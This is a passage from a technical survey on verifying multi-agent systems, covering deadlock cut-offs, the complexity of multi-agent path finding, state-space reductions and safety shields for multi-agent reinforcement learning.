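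Goubault imagines that a is an outbound plane ticket, b is the return ticket, and two booking offices write their customers' names on them. In the second pair of programs, one of the three classes ends with one customer's name on the outbound ticket and the other's on the return. A safety check that tested only the two runs in which the offices take turns would miss this outcome.

With three or more agents, two runs can be inequivalent even when one can be deformed into the other in the ordinary sense. Goubault had long expected this to be impossible, then found a three-process program in which it happens. Raussen's 2005 paper describes a simpler space with two separate wedge-shaped obstacles, one behind the other. Ordinary deformation can move a path out of the gap between them, but only through intermediate paths on which an agent goes backwards. The space therefore has inequivalent runs,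 even though every loop in it can be shrunk to a point.

In the PV model, the designer must know in advance what each agent will claim and in what order, and agents that branch or repeat actions need extra constructions. *Sculptures in Concurrency* (Fahrenberg, Johansen and colleagues, 2018) shows that certain natural systems without loops cannot be described as a cube with pieces removed.

### Deadlocks and livelocks as singularities

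*The Singularity Theory of Concurrent Programs* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a broader theory that would also cover *livelocks*, in which agents keep acting but make no progress, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. In this theory, a deadlock is a region that runs are drawn into and can't leave, and a livelock is a loop that can't be shrunk to a point. Zhang considers only fair runs, in which any agent that keeps getting the chance to act eventually does. The central theorem is that a program has a livelock if and only if a certain homology group, which counts holes in the space of fair runs, is not zero.

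The paper states six theorems but proves none of them, and it reports no tool or experiments. The livelock theorem is false as stated. Suppose Alice and Bob each claim cell a once and release it. The missing state in which both hold a leaves a hole, so the group is non-zero, but every run ends after four actions, so there is no livelock. Zhang concedes in the discussion of limitations that a non-zero group may come from a harmless loop, such as a server handling requests, which contradicts the theorem's "if and only if". The paper's small programming language has no way to repeat an action, so no program written in it can have a livelock.

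The part on deadlocks is sounder but adds little. Its traps are much like the inescapable parts in Burns and Tang's proposal for directed complexes, except that the traps contain no finished state. Standard graph algorithms already find these traps. Zhang hopes to avoid searching every state, but the construction starts with the graph of all reachable states. The 1998 algorithm needs only the boxes, which it gets from the agents' lists of claims and releases.

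## When checking small groups of agents is enough

A room with n cells can hold k identical agents in C(n, k) ways, the number of ways to choose k cells out of n. In a 10×10 room, two agents have 4,950 possible states, five have about 75 million, and 50 have about 10²⁹. If the agents are distinguishable, for example because each has its own destination, each choice of 50 cells allows 50! arrangements, for a total of about 3 × 10⁹³ states.

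A computer can check 4,950 states in an instant but cannot list 10²⁹, so the designer of a large team of agents would like to check small groups and infer that the whole team is safe. Whether that inference is valid depends on the guarantee.

### Pairs are enough to detect collisions

A collision involves two agents, so checking pairs is enough to detect one. Checking pairs is also enough for the curvature test, because by the collision theorem every failure involves two agents a knight's move or two diagonal steps apart. A third agent can only remove such a failure, by standing in a cell that must be empty for the failure to occur. So if every pair would pass the test alone in the room, the whole state passes, however many agents there are.

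The check also takes little computation. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, but the lookup described earlier reads at most 64 cells per agent, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of agents.

Checking pairs of agents is not enough to find an escape, though. In an earlier example, a robot on a ring of eight cells could stay ahead of one hostile trolley forever. Two trolleys can trap it by approaching from both sides, even though it is safe from either one alone, so shields computed separately for each pair would not protect it.

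### A cut-off for deadlocks

Deadlocks can also involve more than two agents. In the PV model, where agents claim and release resources of limited capacity, Fajstrup proves that a team can deadlock if and only if some group of at most M of its members can, where

M = the sum of the capacities of all the resources.

Such a number is a *cut-off*.

The proof relies on the fact that agents holding no resources don't contribute to a deadlock. Suppose a large team is deadlocked, so every unfinished agent is waiting for a resource that others hold at full capacity. Removing all the agents that hold nothing frees no resources, so the remaining agents are still stuck. Each of them holds at least one resource, so there are at most M of them. Conversely, if a small group can deadlock, so can the whole team, because the other agents can first run to the end, one at a time, and leave the group to deadlock.

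For example, suppose three cells a, b and c form a loop, and each agent goes once around it, claiming the next cell before it releases the last:

T = Pa Pb Va Pc Vb Pa Vc Va

Each cell has capacity 1, so M is 3. Two agents running this program never deadlock. An agent that is waiting holds at most one cell, so when both are waiting, at least one of the three cells is free, and one of the agents can take it. Three agents can deadlock at (6, 2, 4):

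| Agent | Progress | Holds | Waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | c | a |
| Bob | 2 | a | b |
| Carol | 4 | b | c |

To get there, Alice first advances to her second claim on a. Carol then passes through a, takes b and asks for c, and Bob takes a and asks for b. Each agent has ten positions, from 0 to 9. Checking three copies therefore covers at most 1,000 joint positions, while checking 100 copies directly would mean covering 10¹⁰⁰.

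Fajstrup constructs a similar program for any set of resources and any capacities that deadlocks with M copies but not with fewer. The formula for M therefore can't be improved in general. On a square grid, the smallest loop is a 2×2 block, where four robots can block each other but three can't. If all four can advance in the same step, this deadlock disappears. *Makespan Bounds for Synchronous Pebble Motion on Graphs* (2026) studies a model that allows such rotations and notes that they change which arrangements the agents can reach.

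The deadlock in the loop depends on the second claim on a. Fajstrup also proves that any number of identical agents is free of deadlock if their program claims each resource at most once. The unfinished agent that is furthest along can always proceed, because only an agent beyond that point could hold the resource it needs, and no unfinished agent is further along. A fleet of robots that all follow the same route and never return to a cell therefore can't deadlock.

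### Bottlenecks and open rooms

Suppose 200 robots share a one-lane bridge with two cells and a charging station with two bays, and have ample space elsewhere. Then M = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If all the robots run the same program, a single check of four copies covers this fleet, and would also cover a fleet of 2,000. If they run three different programs, there are 15 combinations of four to check. If all 200 programs are different, there are about 65 million groups of four, and checking them all is still feasible if the programs are short.

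In an open 10×10 room where robots may claim any cell, M is 100. The room can't hold more than 100 robots anyway, so the theorem saves no checking. More generally, each robot inside the contested area holds at least one cell, so the area never contains more than M robots. The theorem helps only with the robots outside, which is why it suits bottlenecks. The theorem also requires agents to hold nothing at the start and end, so it doesn't cover a robot that parks permanently on a contested cell.

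The cut-off depends on the property as well as on the resources, so checking pairs can be enough for one property of a program but not for another. A run is *serializable* if it is equivalent to one in which the agents act one after another. Fajstrup proves that when all capacities are 1 and the agents run the same program without loops or branches, checking two copies is enough to determine whether every run is serializable for any number of agents. If the programs differ, deciding whether all runs are serializable is NP-complete.

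### Teams of unknown size

Other models have cut-offs. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, consider identical robots that move forward along a track. Each robot should stop at position 2, 3 or 4, but its sensor may be wrong by one position. A robot that stops as soon as its sensor shows 3 or more always succeeds, since the sensor can't show 3 before position 2 and must show at least 3 at position 4.

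A designer might also want to know whether a robot that has stopped can be sure that every other robot is in the target area. Checking this directly for a large team is often infeasible, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of robots. Kouvaros and Lomuscio answer such questions for any number of robots by checking a single team whose size is the cut-off. Their method excludes properties that refer to "the next step", because such properties can be used to count the agents, which makes the problem undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

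*Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) notes that, in a sense, a cut-off always exists for any given system and safety property. For instance, if extra agents never remove a danger, the size of the smallest unsafe team is a cut-off, and if no team is unsafe, any number is a cut-off. But a designer who knows that a cut-off exists still doesn't know its value, which can be enormous. For processes that communicate by broadcast, no tower of exponentials of fixed height can bound the cut-off in terms of the size of the process.

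The size of the environment can also be unknown. Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017), in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, ask whether a robot algorithm is safe on rings of every size. They prove that this question is decidable if the robots move in step and undecidable in general if each moves at its own pace.

### Whether the agents can reach their destinations

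Agents that move one at a time into empty cells never collide, however many there are. Determining whether they can reach their destinations is harder, and determining how soon is harder still. Arrival time also matters for safety, because a requirement with a deadline is a safety property.

*A Linear Time Algorithm for the Feasibility of Pebble Motion on Graphs* (Yu, 2013) shows how to decide whether any plan exists in time proportional to the size of the floor plan. The test covers the whole team, and checking small groups can't replace it. On a 4×4 grid, 14 numbered tiles can reach every arrangement, but 15 tiles can reach only half of them, so checking every group of 14 would not reveal the problem.

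Narrow passages require more empty space. For two rooms joined by a three-cell corridor, a theorem in the survey *The Complexity of Change* (2013) implies that distinguishable agents need at least six empty cells to reach every arrangement. With five, some arrangements are unreachable, even though each agent could reach its destination if it were alone.

Small changes to the rules can make the question much harder. *Goal Staying Makes Sum-of-Costs Anonymous Multi-Agent Path Finding NP-Hard* (Ma, 2026) lists results for many variants. With one-way passages, deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete in general, but it can be done efficiently if every place can be reached from every other.

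A clearance rule has an even stronger effect. Without one, identical agents on a connected floor can always get from one set of cells to any other of the same size. But if no two agents may ever be in neighbouring cells, the survey reports that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as NP-complete, even on flat maps where each place has at most three neighbours. *Reconfiguration of Squares Using a Constant Number of Moves Each* reports that the question is also PSPACE-hard for unit squares that slide freely inside a polygon instead of moving on a grid, whether or not the polygon has holes.

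### Finding the best plan

Even when a plan clearly exists, finding the best one is usually hard. The table summarises the results on general floor plans, where "efficient" means running in polynomial time.

| Agents | Does a plan exist? | Earliest time for all to arrive | Fewest steps in total | Lowest sum of arrival times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | Always, if the floor is connected | Efficient | Efficient | NP-hard if agents stay at their goals, efficient if they disappear |
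| Two teams | Efficient | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| All different | Efficient | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Ma proved the NP-hard result in the first row in August 2026. The efficient methods treat interchangeable agents as a flow through many copies of the floor, one for each time step. An agent that stays at its goal permanently blocks that cell, and the flow calculation can produce too low a total by leaving half an agent there while the other half moves on. In a six-cell example, it gives a total of 6, but whole agents need 7.

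Geft (2026), in *Hardness of Multi-Agent Path Finding on Trees*, proves that the other two rows remain hard on very simple maps, in which several dead-end lanes meet at one junction. The proof for distinguishable agents starts with robots that move between lanes three cells deep, where only the robot nearest the junction can leave. Geft makes Bob wait for Alice by adding two helpers:

1. The first helper blocks Bob's way out, and its goal is the innermost cell of another lane.
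2. The second helper occupies that cell, and its goal is in front of Alice's goal.
3. If nobody makes a detour, Alice must arrive first, then the second helper, then the first helper, and only then can Bob leave.

If three robots wait for each other in a circle, one helper has to step aside into a spare lane. With three robots and six helpers, the plan then takes ten trips between lanes instead of nine. In general, the number of extra trips is the smallest number of waiting relations whose removal would break every circle, and finding this number is NP-hard. The spare lanes guarantee that a plan exists, so only the best plan is hard to find.

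Geft calls the result for two teams the first proof that minimising total moves is hard when agents within a team are interchangeable. *The Complexity of Change* had already stated in 2013 that a single special agent among identical ones makes the problem NP-complete, but left the full details to a thesis.

These results make it very unlikely that checking small groups is enough for distinguishable agents. Suppose that, for some fixed M, all the agents could meet a deadline whenever every group of M could. Checking each group would then solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, because the number of groups and the number of joint positions in each group grow only polynomially when M is fixed. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do this.

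Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Motion Planning is FPT on Discretized Simple Polygons*, note that even on a full rectangular grid, it is also NP-hard to decide whether all robots can arrive within a certain constant number of steps. Minimising the total distance is easier when there are few robots. They give an algorithm for grid rooms without holes whose running time may grow very quickly with the number of robots k, but grows only polynomially with the size of the room. It first reduces the problem to cases where no robot's detour exceeds a constant times k⁵ steps, whatever the size of the room.

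The proof no longer holds if the room contains even one hole, such as a pillar. *The Reeb Structure of Bend Distance in Grid Domains* (Li and Ding, 2026) shows that, around a hole, routes with equally few turns can approach the same area from different sides, which invalidates some of the geometric facts the algorithm uses. The paper describes what remains true, but it is not yet known whether a similar algorithm exists for rooms with holes.

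Two other recent results show that coordination can be hard even when each agent has few possible moves or the plan is short. *On the complexity of constrained reconfiguration and motion planning* (Bousquet, El Sabeh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that each move exactly once, in an order that respects given constraints. Finding an order is easy when each agent has one possible move, but the general problem is NP-complete when each has two, such as turning a robotic arm clockwise or anticlockwise. The special case of real arms may be easier. *Even Loose Proximity Constraints Make Makespan-optimal Unlabeled Multi-agent Pathfinding Hard* (2026) considers interchangeable agents that must stay near each other. Finding a two-step plan for them is NP-hard unless the permitted range is close to the diameter of the map.

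However, a team can be safe without the best plan. If distinguishable agents on a map with n cells can reach their destinations, they can do so in O(n³) moves, and known algorithms find such a plan efficiently. The hardness results matter when a designer wants to guarantee a tight deadline.

### Reductions that keep a proof exact

When no small group is enough, a computer can still reduce the work without weakening the proof, for example by using symmetry. If swapping two agents changes neither the possible moves nor the property, the computer can treat both arrangements as one state. *Model Repair via Symmetry* (2022) notes that the computation needed to check the reduced model grows linearly with the model's size. Burns and Tang's state count already treats the 50 agents as identical, which divides the number of states by 50!, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴.

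The shape of the room helps much less. A square room has eight rotations and reflections, counting the one that changes nothing, which can reduce the number of states by a factor of at most eight. For two identical agents in a 3×3 room, they reduce 36 states to eight. If one corner holds lava, only one reflection leaves the room unchanged, and the number of states falls only from 36 to 21.

Some large networks have little symmetry overall, but many of their parts look alike. In *Symmetry Reduction for the Local Mu-Calculus*, Namjoshi and Trefler (2019) check one representative of each kind of neighbourhood, including everything its neighbours might do to it. If a safety property of the neighbourhood passes this check, it holds throughout the network. For a family of rings, one representative can cover every size. A failed check may be a false alarm, because neighbours in the local model can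 do things that the full network would prevent. Namjoshi and Trefler prove that the check is exact if a neighbour's effect doesn't depend on its internal state. Their neighbourhoods are fixed, so a gridworld designer would probably have to model the cells as the network's members, with agents passing between them.

Another way is partial-order reduction, which skips equivalent orders of moves by exploring only some of the available moves at each state. If ten agents can each make one independent move, there are 3,628,800 possible orders and 1,024 states, but a program that follows a single order visits only 11 states. *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!* (Valmari, 2015) explains that the basic method finds the same terminal states as a full search, so it misses no deadlocks.

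The basic method can miss collisions, though. Suppose Carol walks back and forth between two cells, far from Alice and Bob. Her moves are independent of theirs, so the program may explore only Carol's moves, return to the first state and stop before Alice or Bob has moved. Valmari calls this the *ignoring problem*. The usual remedies make the program explore more moves, which reduces the savings.

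Valmari's remedy is to change the model so that a terminal state is always reachable, for example by letting each agent stop permanently. The basic method then preserves safety properties without further conditions, and the program can check from the reduced model whether the change was sufficient. Letting agents stop can also expose other mistakes. In Valmari's model of an algorithm that lets programs take turns, one program could wait forever after the other had stopped. The original model did not reveal this error because the other program always came back. A gridworld with only reversible moves has no terminal states unless the agents are completely stuck, so a designer using this method there would need to add a move for stopping.

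## Shields for several agents

When a designer controls every agent in a room, a shield can treat them all as one player. The deletion algorithm for the safe set then needs a single change: it looks for a joint action instead of one agent's action. If a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists what each of the n agents does, one pass computes

F(Z) = {s ∉ B : some joint action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ Z}.

The algorithm computes the largest set of states from which the agents, acting together, can avoid harm forever. A *central shield* allows exactly the joint actions whose outcomes all lie in this set.

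Suppose Alice and Bob stand on either side of an empty cell, and each chooses 1 to step into it or 0 to wait. This is a concrete version of the minimal example from Adalat and colleagues, in which only (1, 1) is unsafe.

| | Bob chooses 0 | Bob chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses 0 | Safe | Safe |
| Alice chooses 1 | Safe | Collision |

An agent's *mask* is the list of actions it may choose from. The central shield allows the three safe pairs, but separate masks for Alice and Bob cannot allow exactly those pairs. Two masks allow all combinations of their actions, which always form a rectangle in the table, while the three safe pairs form an L.

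If each mask must be safe against anything the other agent may do, both masks contain only 0, and (0, 0) is the only joint action left. Alice then can't go first, even if that would give the team the highest reward. If Bob promises to choose 0, Alice's mask can contain both 0 and 1, so the team may play (0, 0) or (1, 0).

### One shield for the whole team

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues built central shields for agents that learn by trial and error. The agents submit their chosen actions to the shield, which replaces the joint action if it is unsafe. The shield changes as few agents' actions as possible and penalises the agents whose actions it changed. If Alice and Bob both choose 1, changing either action is enough to make the joint action safe, so the rule doesn't determine whose action the shield changes.

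The shield can prevent collisions in a corridor without a full map, by modeling only how each joint action changes the distance between the two agents. The agents still have to learn where the walls and targets are.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested the shield on four grid maps, each with two agents heading for separate targets. They also tried the usual alternative of raising the penalty for collisions. With a simple learning algorithm, higher penalties didn't eliminate collisions, and on two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets. A better algorithm, CQ-learning, still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions on the four maps after training. With the central shield, the agents had no collisions, and on three of the maps they also earned more reward.

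The computation needed for a central shield grows quickly with the number of agents, though. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have almost 10 million, and the number of states grows exponentially too. On these maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents. A central shield also has to receive every agent's choice before any of them moves.

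### Shields attached to places

The same paper proposes dividing the floor into blocks and giving each block its own *factored shield*, which monitors whichever agents are inside. To move to another block, an agent must request to leave one shield and join the other. If either request is denied, the agent stays where it is.

Suppose a border runs between cells 3 and 4 of a corridor. Bob stands in cell 3, Alice is in cell 4 and wants to move to cell 3, and Carol is in cell 5 and wants to follow Alice into cell 4. The left shield blocks Alice's move because Bob is in cell 3. The right shield must therefore keep Carol out of cell 4 until Alice has left. With this precaution, the approved actions are safe together, because each shield covers the agents that stay in its block and an agent can cross only if both shields approve.

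When Alice and Bob can both move into the same empty cell, a factored shield still allows all three safe pairs of moves, even if a border between blocks separates them. The shield treats Bob's step into Alice's block as a request to join and checks it together with Alice's step. With 3×3 blocks, the agents had no collisions on any of the four maps, but because of this precaution they needed up to two more steps on average than with the central shield.

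Factored shields can also handle larger teams. In a test with a shield for each 5×5 block, four agents moved as particles through an open space divided into small steps and had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, the same learning algorithm caused about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in another, though the unshielded agents earned more reward in the second task. Each shield can still cover only a limited number of agents, and the designer has to choose the blocks by hand.

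### Shields that merge when agents meet

Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attach shields to agents instead of places. At every step, the program does the following:

1. It groups agents that are close to each other.
2. It gives each group one shield, merging or splitting the previous shields where the groups have changed.
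3. It recomputes any shield that has expired or that an agent is about to leave.
4. It replaces unsafe joint actions within each group.

Each shield solves the safety game for only the next k steps so that it is fast enough to run while the agents move. In the example, Alice and Bob would share a shield and so keep all three safe pairs.

The grouping has to be wide enough that, on a grid, any two agents within two moves of each other share a shield.

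The short lookahead is a more serious problem, because a shield that covers only the next k steps does not in general guarantee safety for ever. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) raise this objection in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. Xiao and colleagues state that the agents are safe at every step because each of them always has such a shield. But suppose a car needs five steps to stop and its shield covers only the next three. The shield allows the car to drive towards a wall until the crash is three steps away, and by then no action can prevent it.

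The objection doesn't apply to collisions on an ordinary grid where every agent can wait. If all the agents are in separate cells, they can stay there forever, so every collision-free state belongs to the safe set and looking one step ahead is enough. In the grid experiments, with four agents per map, neither factored nor dynamic shields allowed any collisions, and the agents with dynamic shields needed fewer steps.

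Xiao and colleagues also tested 4, 8 and 12 agents that move with momentum and can brake. The shielded agents had no collisions. With 12 agents in one task, a version that relied on safety rewards instead of shields averaged 38.2 collisions. In a last experiment, they removed the brake and had the program learn from 300,000 practice runs how the agents move. With eight agents, the safety rate then stayed above 90 per cent but was no longer perfect. Because the experiment changed two things at once, it is unclear whether the collisions came from errors in the learned model or from agents that could no longer stop in time.

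If all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single central shield, with the same exponential cost.

### Masks without communication

A central, factored or dynamic shield compares the choices of several agents before any of them moves. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis remove this step in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They compute a central shield in advance and reduce it to one mask per agent. In every state, every combination of actions the masks allow must be safe, a property the paper calls *Cartesian*. The shield must also be *unambiguous*, meaning each agent can determine the shield's next state from its own observations.

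The second condition can fail when a shield needs memory. Suppose each agent controls a valve and can observe the water flowing through every valve but not the positions of the others' valves. If water sometimes stops flowing through an open valve by chance, an agent that sees no flow through another agent's valve can't tell whether that valve is open or closed. If the shield's next state depends on the difference, the agents can no longer keep their copies of the shield in agreement.

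For each state of the central shield, the algorithm builds the masks as follows:

1. It picks any safe joint action and puts each agent's part of it into that agent's mask.
2. It takes the agents in turn and considers adding each of their other actions.
3. It adds an action only if every joint action that this would allow, given the other agents' current masks, is safe and keeps the next state unambiguous.

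Suppose the algorithm starts from (0, 0) and considers Alice first. Adding 1 to her mask allows (1, 0), which is safe. Adding 1 to Bob's mask would then allow (0, 1) but also (1, 1), which is unsafe, so the algorithm rejects it. Alice therefore gets the right of way, but Bob would get it if the algorithm started from (0, 1).

Melcer and colleagues prove that the masks always enforce the central shield's safety rule. If the central shield is already Cartesian and unambiguous, the masks are also as permissive as possible. Otherwise, the result depends on the arbitrary starting action and the order of the agents. The algorithm does not use rewards, so it may give priority to the agent whose move is worth less.

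In practice, the masks excluded few actions. For two agents on a grid, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the masks allowed 22.07. These averages include positions where the agents are too far apart to conflict, so the difference is larger where they meet. Over ten training runs per setting on the same four maps, no violations occurred with either kind of shield, and neither kind consistently led to higher reward.

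A test in which the agents had momentum gives better evidence for the value of a shield with memory. The agents observed only their relative position, not their speed. From random starting positions, unshielded agents committed 115.7 violations per 100 test episodes, while shielded agents committed none because the shield could infer their speed from changes in position.

The method saves communication but still requires computing a central shield. With only two agents, the central shield for the grid had 71,130 states before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicates and unreachable states. Computing it took about five minutes, and decomposing it took less than 30 seconds.

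### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues replace the central shield with a separate shield for each agent. Each agent gets its own safety property and computes its shield using only the variables it can observe.

Suppose Alice's model in the example contains only her own choice. Choosing 1 could lead to (1, 0), which is safe, or (1, 1), which is not. If she counted a choice as safe whenever it could turn out well, she would allow 1. Bob would do the same, and they could collide. Brorholt and colleagues therefore count an observation as safe only if every full state consistent with it is safe. This rule is sound, but it allows both agents only 0, and in harder problems it may leave no shield at all.

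The designer can solve this problem by numbering the agents and giving each agent i a safety property φᵢ as its promise. Together, φ₁, …, φₙ must imply safety for the whole team. When computing the shield for agent i, the designer removes all behaviour that would break the promises of agents 1 to i − 1. The central theorem states that the team is safe if all these local shields exist and together leave at least one joint action in every state. The proof goes through the agents in order. Agent 1's shield relies on no other agent's promise, so it enforces φ₁. Agent 2's assumption therefore holds, so its shield enforces φ₂, and so on.

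In the example, Bob's property can be "always choose 0". Alice then needs no restriction, because Bob's property already rules out (1, 1).

The main test is a line of ten cars. The front car drives freely, and each of the other nine can brake, coast or accelerate once per second. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. A car in the middle can't guarantee this for the gap in front of it, because the car behind may crash into it and bring it to a standstill, and it then can't avoid a crash with the car in front. Instead, each car guarantees that it will never hit the car in front. The rear car has no car behind it, so its guarantee doesn't depend on any other car's. The next car's guarantee relies on the rear car's, and so on up the line.

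Local shields take much less time to compute than a central shield. For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. For the full problem, one local shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and all nine controlled cars could use a copy of it.

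The second test is a chemical plant with ten storage tanks, where the guarantees depend on one another in a more complicated way. No tank may overflow, and the last two must never run dry because they supply customers. Controlling tank 9 alone can't guarantee this, since its outside supplier can't always meet the demand. The guarantee also requires that the tanks feeding it never run dry, which in turn depends on the tanks before them. Computing the shields for the whole plant took less than a second.

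An order also helps with learning. If no agent depends on a later one, the program can train the agents one at a time, so that each practises under the conditions it will meet later. In the line of cars, where a lower cost means smaller gaps, this reduced the cost to 26,435, compared with about 71,900 for shielded cars that acted at random. MAPPO, a standard method without shields, reached 16,854 in its best run, in which the cars followed each other very closely and risked a crash. Safety clearly reduced performance compared with that run, but most of the other MAPPO runs did much worse because of crashes.

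The designer has to find the promises, a task Brorholt and colleagues describe as an art. The promises must also fit into an order, so the method excludes teams whose members depend on each other.

### Promises that depend on each other

Suppose two agents must lift an item that is too heavy for one of them, and a failed attempt counts as unsafe. Each agent promises to lift whenever both are next to the item, and never to make a failed attempt. Each can keep its promise only if the other lifts at the same moment, so neither can come first in an order where each agent relies only on the promises of those before it.

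Circular reasoning of this kind can allow unsafe joint actions. In the example with the empty cell, Alice could allow herself both 0 and 1 assuming that Bob chooses 0, while Bob allows himself both assuming that Alice chooses 0. Each mask is safe if its assumption is true, but neither mask ensures the other's assumption, so both agents may choose 1.

Adalat and colleagues avoid this mistake by checking all the promises at once. Their *contract* contains one obligation per agent, written in the safety part of linear temporal logic. A monitor automaton tracks each obligation. A state of the product is x = (s, q₁, …, qₙ), where s is the state of the environment and qᵢ is the state of agent i's monitor. For a set W of these states, they define

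T(W) is the set of all x for which no monitor is in a bad state and there is some rectangle R = R₁ × … × Rₙ such that Post(x, a) ⊆ W for every a in R.

Each Rᵢ is a non-empty set of actions for agent i. The computer starts with the set of all product states and applies T until the set stops changing. The result is the greatest fixed point of T, called the rectangular winning region.

A contract is *certified* if its obligations together imply the team's safety rule and the starting state lies in the winning region. In each state of the region, the computer then chooses one suitable rectangle, whose sides become the agents' masks. If several are suitable, it chooses the one with the most entries in its masks and breaks ties by a fixed rule.

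Requiring a rectangle doesn't remove any states from the region. A single joint action is itself a rectangle, with one action per agent, so a state stays in the region whenever a central controller could meet all the obligations from there. Without a central controller, however, the agents can lose some safe joint actions, because the masks can allow only one rectangle at a time. If the safe joint actions form an L, for example, the masks must exclude some of them.

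If Bob must always choose 0, the rectangle allows both choices for Alice and only 0 for Bob. For the heavy item, the rectangle in which both agents must lift is safe when both are next to the item. The faulty masks for the empty cell fail the check because their rectangle contains (1, 1).

The soundness proof is the same as for the single-agent safe set, except that rectangles replace single actions. As long as every agent chooses from its mask, the joint action lies in the chosen rectangle, so the run never leaves the winning region. No monitor ever reaches a bad state, so all the obligations hold, and together they imply the team's safety rule. The circular dependence between the agents' promises doesn't make the proof unsound, because the computer has already checked every combination of actions that the masks allow, and the agents never have to establish one promise before another.

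### Choosing among contracts

A safe contract can still exclude the best behaviour. The contract that binds Bob does this if the team earns most from (0, 1). Adalat and colleagues therefore generate many candidate contracts before training, keep those that the computer certifies, and let the agents try them. The selection program runs one contract for a block of episodes and records the team's reward. It favours contracts that have recently earned high rewards or that it has rarely tried.

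They prove that this library contains the best safe policy if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, and if some certified contract allows its joint action in every state it reaches. For Alice and Bob, a library with two contracts, one binding each of them, covers all three safe pairs. The theorem is close to a restatement of its condition, and it doesn't give the designer a way to check whether a particular library meets that condition. It does show that decentralised masks need not reduce reward if the library is rich enough.

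The agents may switch contracts only between episodes, and all of them must switch together. Under this restriction, switching never breaks the safety rule. If they switched at different times, Alice could still be using the contract that binds Bob after Bob had switched to the one that binds Alice, and both would be free to choose 1.

### Results on six tasks

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithm variants: eight without shields, five with ordinary shields and two with contracts. Each ran three times for a million steps per task. In this comparison, "factored" shields are masks that must be safe whatever the teammates do, not the shields attached to blocks of floor.

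| Task | Safety rule | Factored shield exists | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatland: two trains meet on a single track | No train is ever deadlocked | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging: two agents lift one item | No attempt to lift fails | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Car Platoon: two cars follow a third | Every gap stays within its limits | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
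| Connector: two agents lay routes on a 5×5 grid | Reserved routes stay clear | No | 4,097 | 81 |
| RWARE: two warehouse robots share a queue | An unloaded robot doesn't block one with a requested shelf | No | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure Plate: two agents hold doors open for a runner | The runner always has a way back | No | 2 | 1 |

In the three tasks where a factored shield exists, the agents with contracts earned more than those with factored shields. Their rewards approached those of a single controller that chose every agent's action under a central shield. The foraging task shows why agents with factored shields earned less. A mask that is safe whatever the teammate does can't include lifting, because the teammate might not lift. A team with such masks is safe but never collects the item.

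In Connector, the agent with a reserved route has no action that would force its teammate off that route. In RWARE, whether a robot blocks the queue depends on what both robots do in the same step. In Pressure Plate, either helper could step off its plate and let a door close behind the runner. A contract requires the helpers to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal. Without the contract, the runner needed a mask that kept it out of both doorways, which made it safe but prevented it from reaching the goal.

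Decentralised masks may still be possible without contracts in these three tasks. A central shield exists for all six tasks, and the algorithm of Melcer and colleagues can turn any central shield into masks, provided that each agent can track the shield's state. Each mask needs to be safe only against actions that the other masks allow. None of the 15 variants uses this algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much contracts would raise reward beyond what a well-chosen right of way achieves.

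The selection program also had few contracts to choose from in some tasks. Pressure Plate, for example, had only one certified contract. In every task, at most two of the retained contracts imposed obligations stricter than the safety rule.

Each team had only two or three learning agents. The fixed point covers every combination of environment state and monitor states, so the computation still grows exponentially with team size. Brorholt and colleagues controlled nine cars, while Adalat and colleagues controlled two, with much lower speeds and shorter gaps. Ordered promises are therefore better for large teams whose dependencies run in one direction, and circular contracts suit small teams whose members need each other's cooperation at the same moment.

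### What the proofs need from the model and the agents

Every design above needs a correct finite model, or at least one that includes everything that could happen. Melcer and colleagues report writing several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones. A decomposition can't repair such a bug, because it enforces whatever the central shield allows.

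The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allows for uncertain probabilities, but it assumes a single decision-maker. A central controller that chooses every agent's action could use it, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Adalat and colleagues leave contracts with probabilistic obligations to future work. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, learn a shield for cooperating agents without being given a model or a safety rule. They build some important properties into the shield's structure, but their method requires every agent to observe the full state.

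Agents that act without communication must also be able to determine their own masks. If Alice can't tell which state the contract is in, she can't look up what it allows her to do. Adalat and colleagues explicitly require that an agent's mask be a function of its own observations and the name of the current contract. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) point out in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* that earlier shields for several agents required all of them to observe the same information, which most real tasks do not allow.

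In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) measured what happens when agents see less. Each agent's shield lists every situation that fits the agent's observations so far and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. The shield fails if there is no such action.

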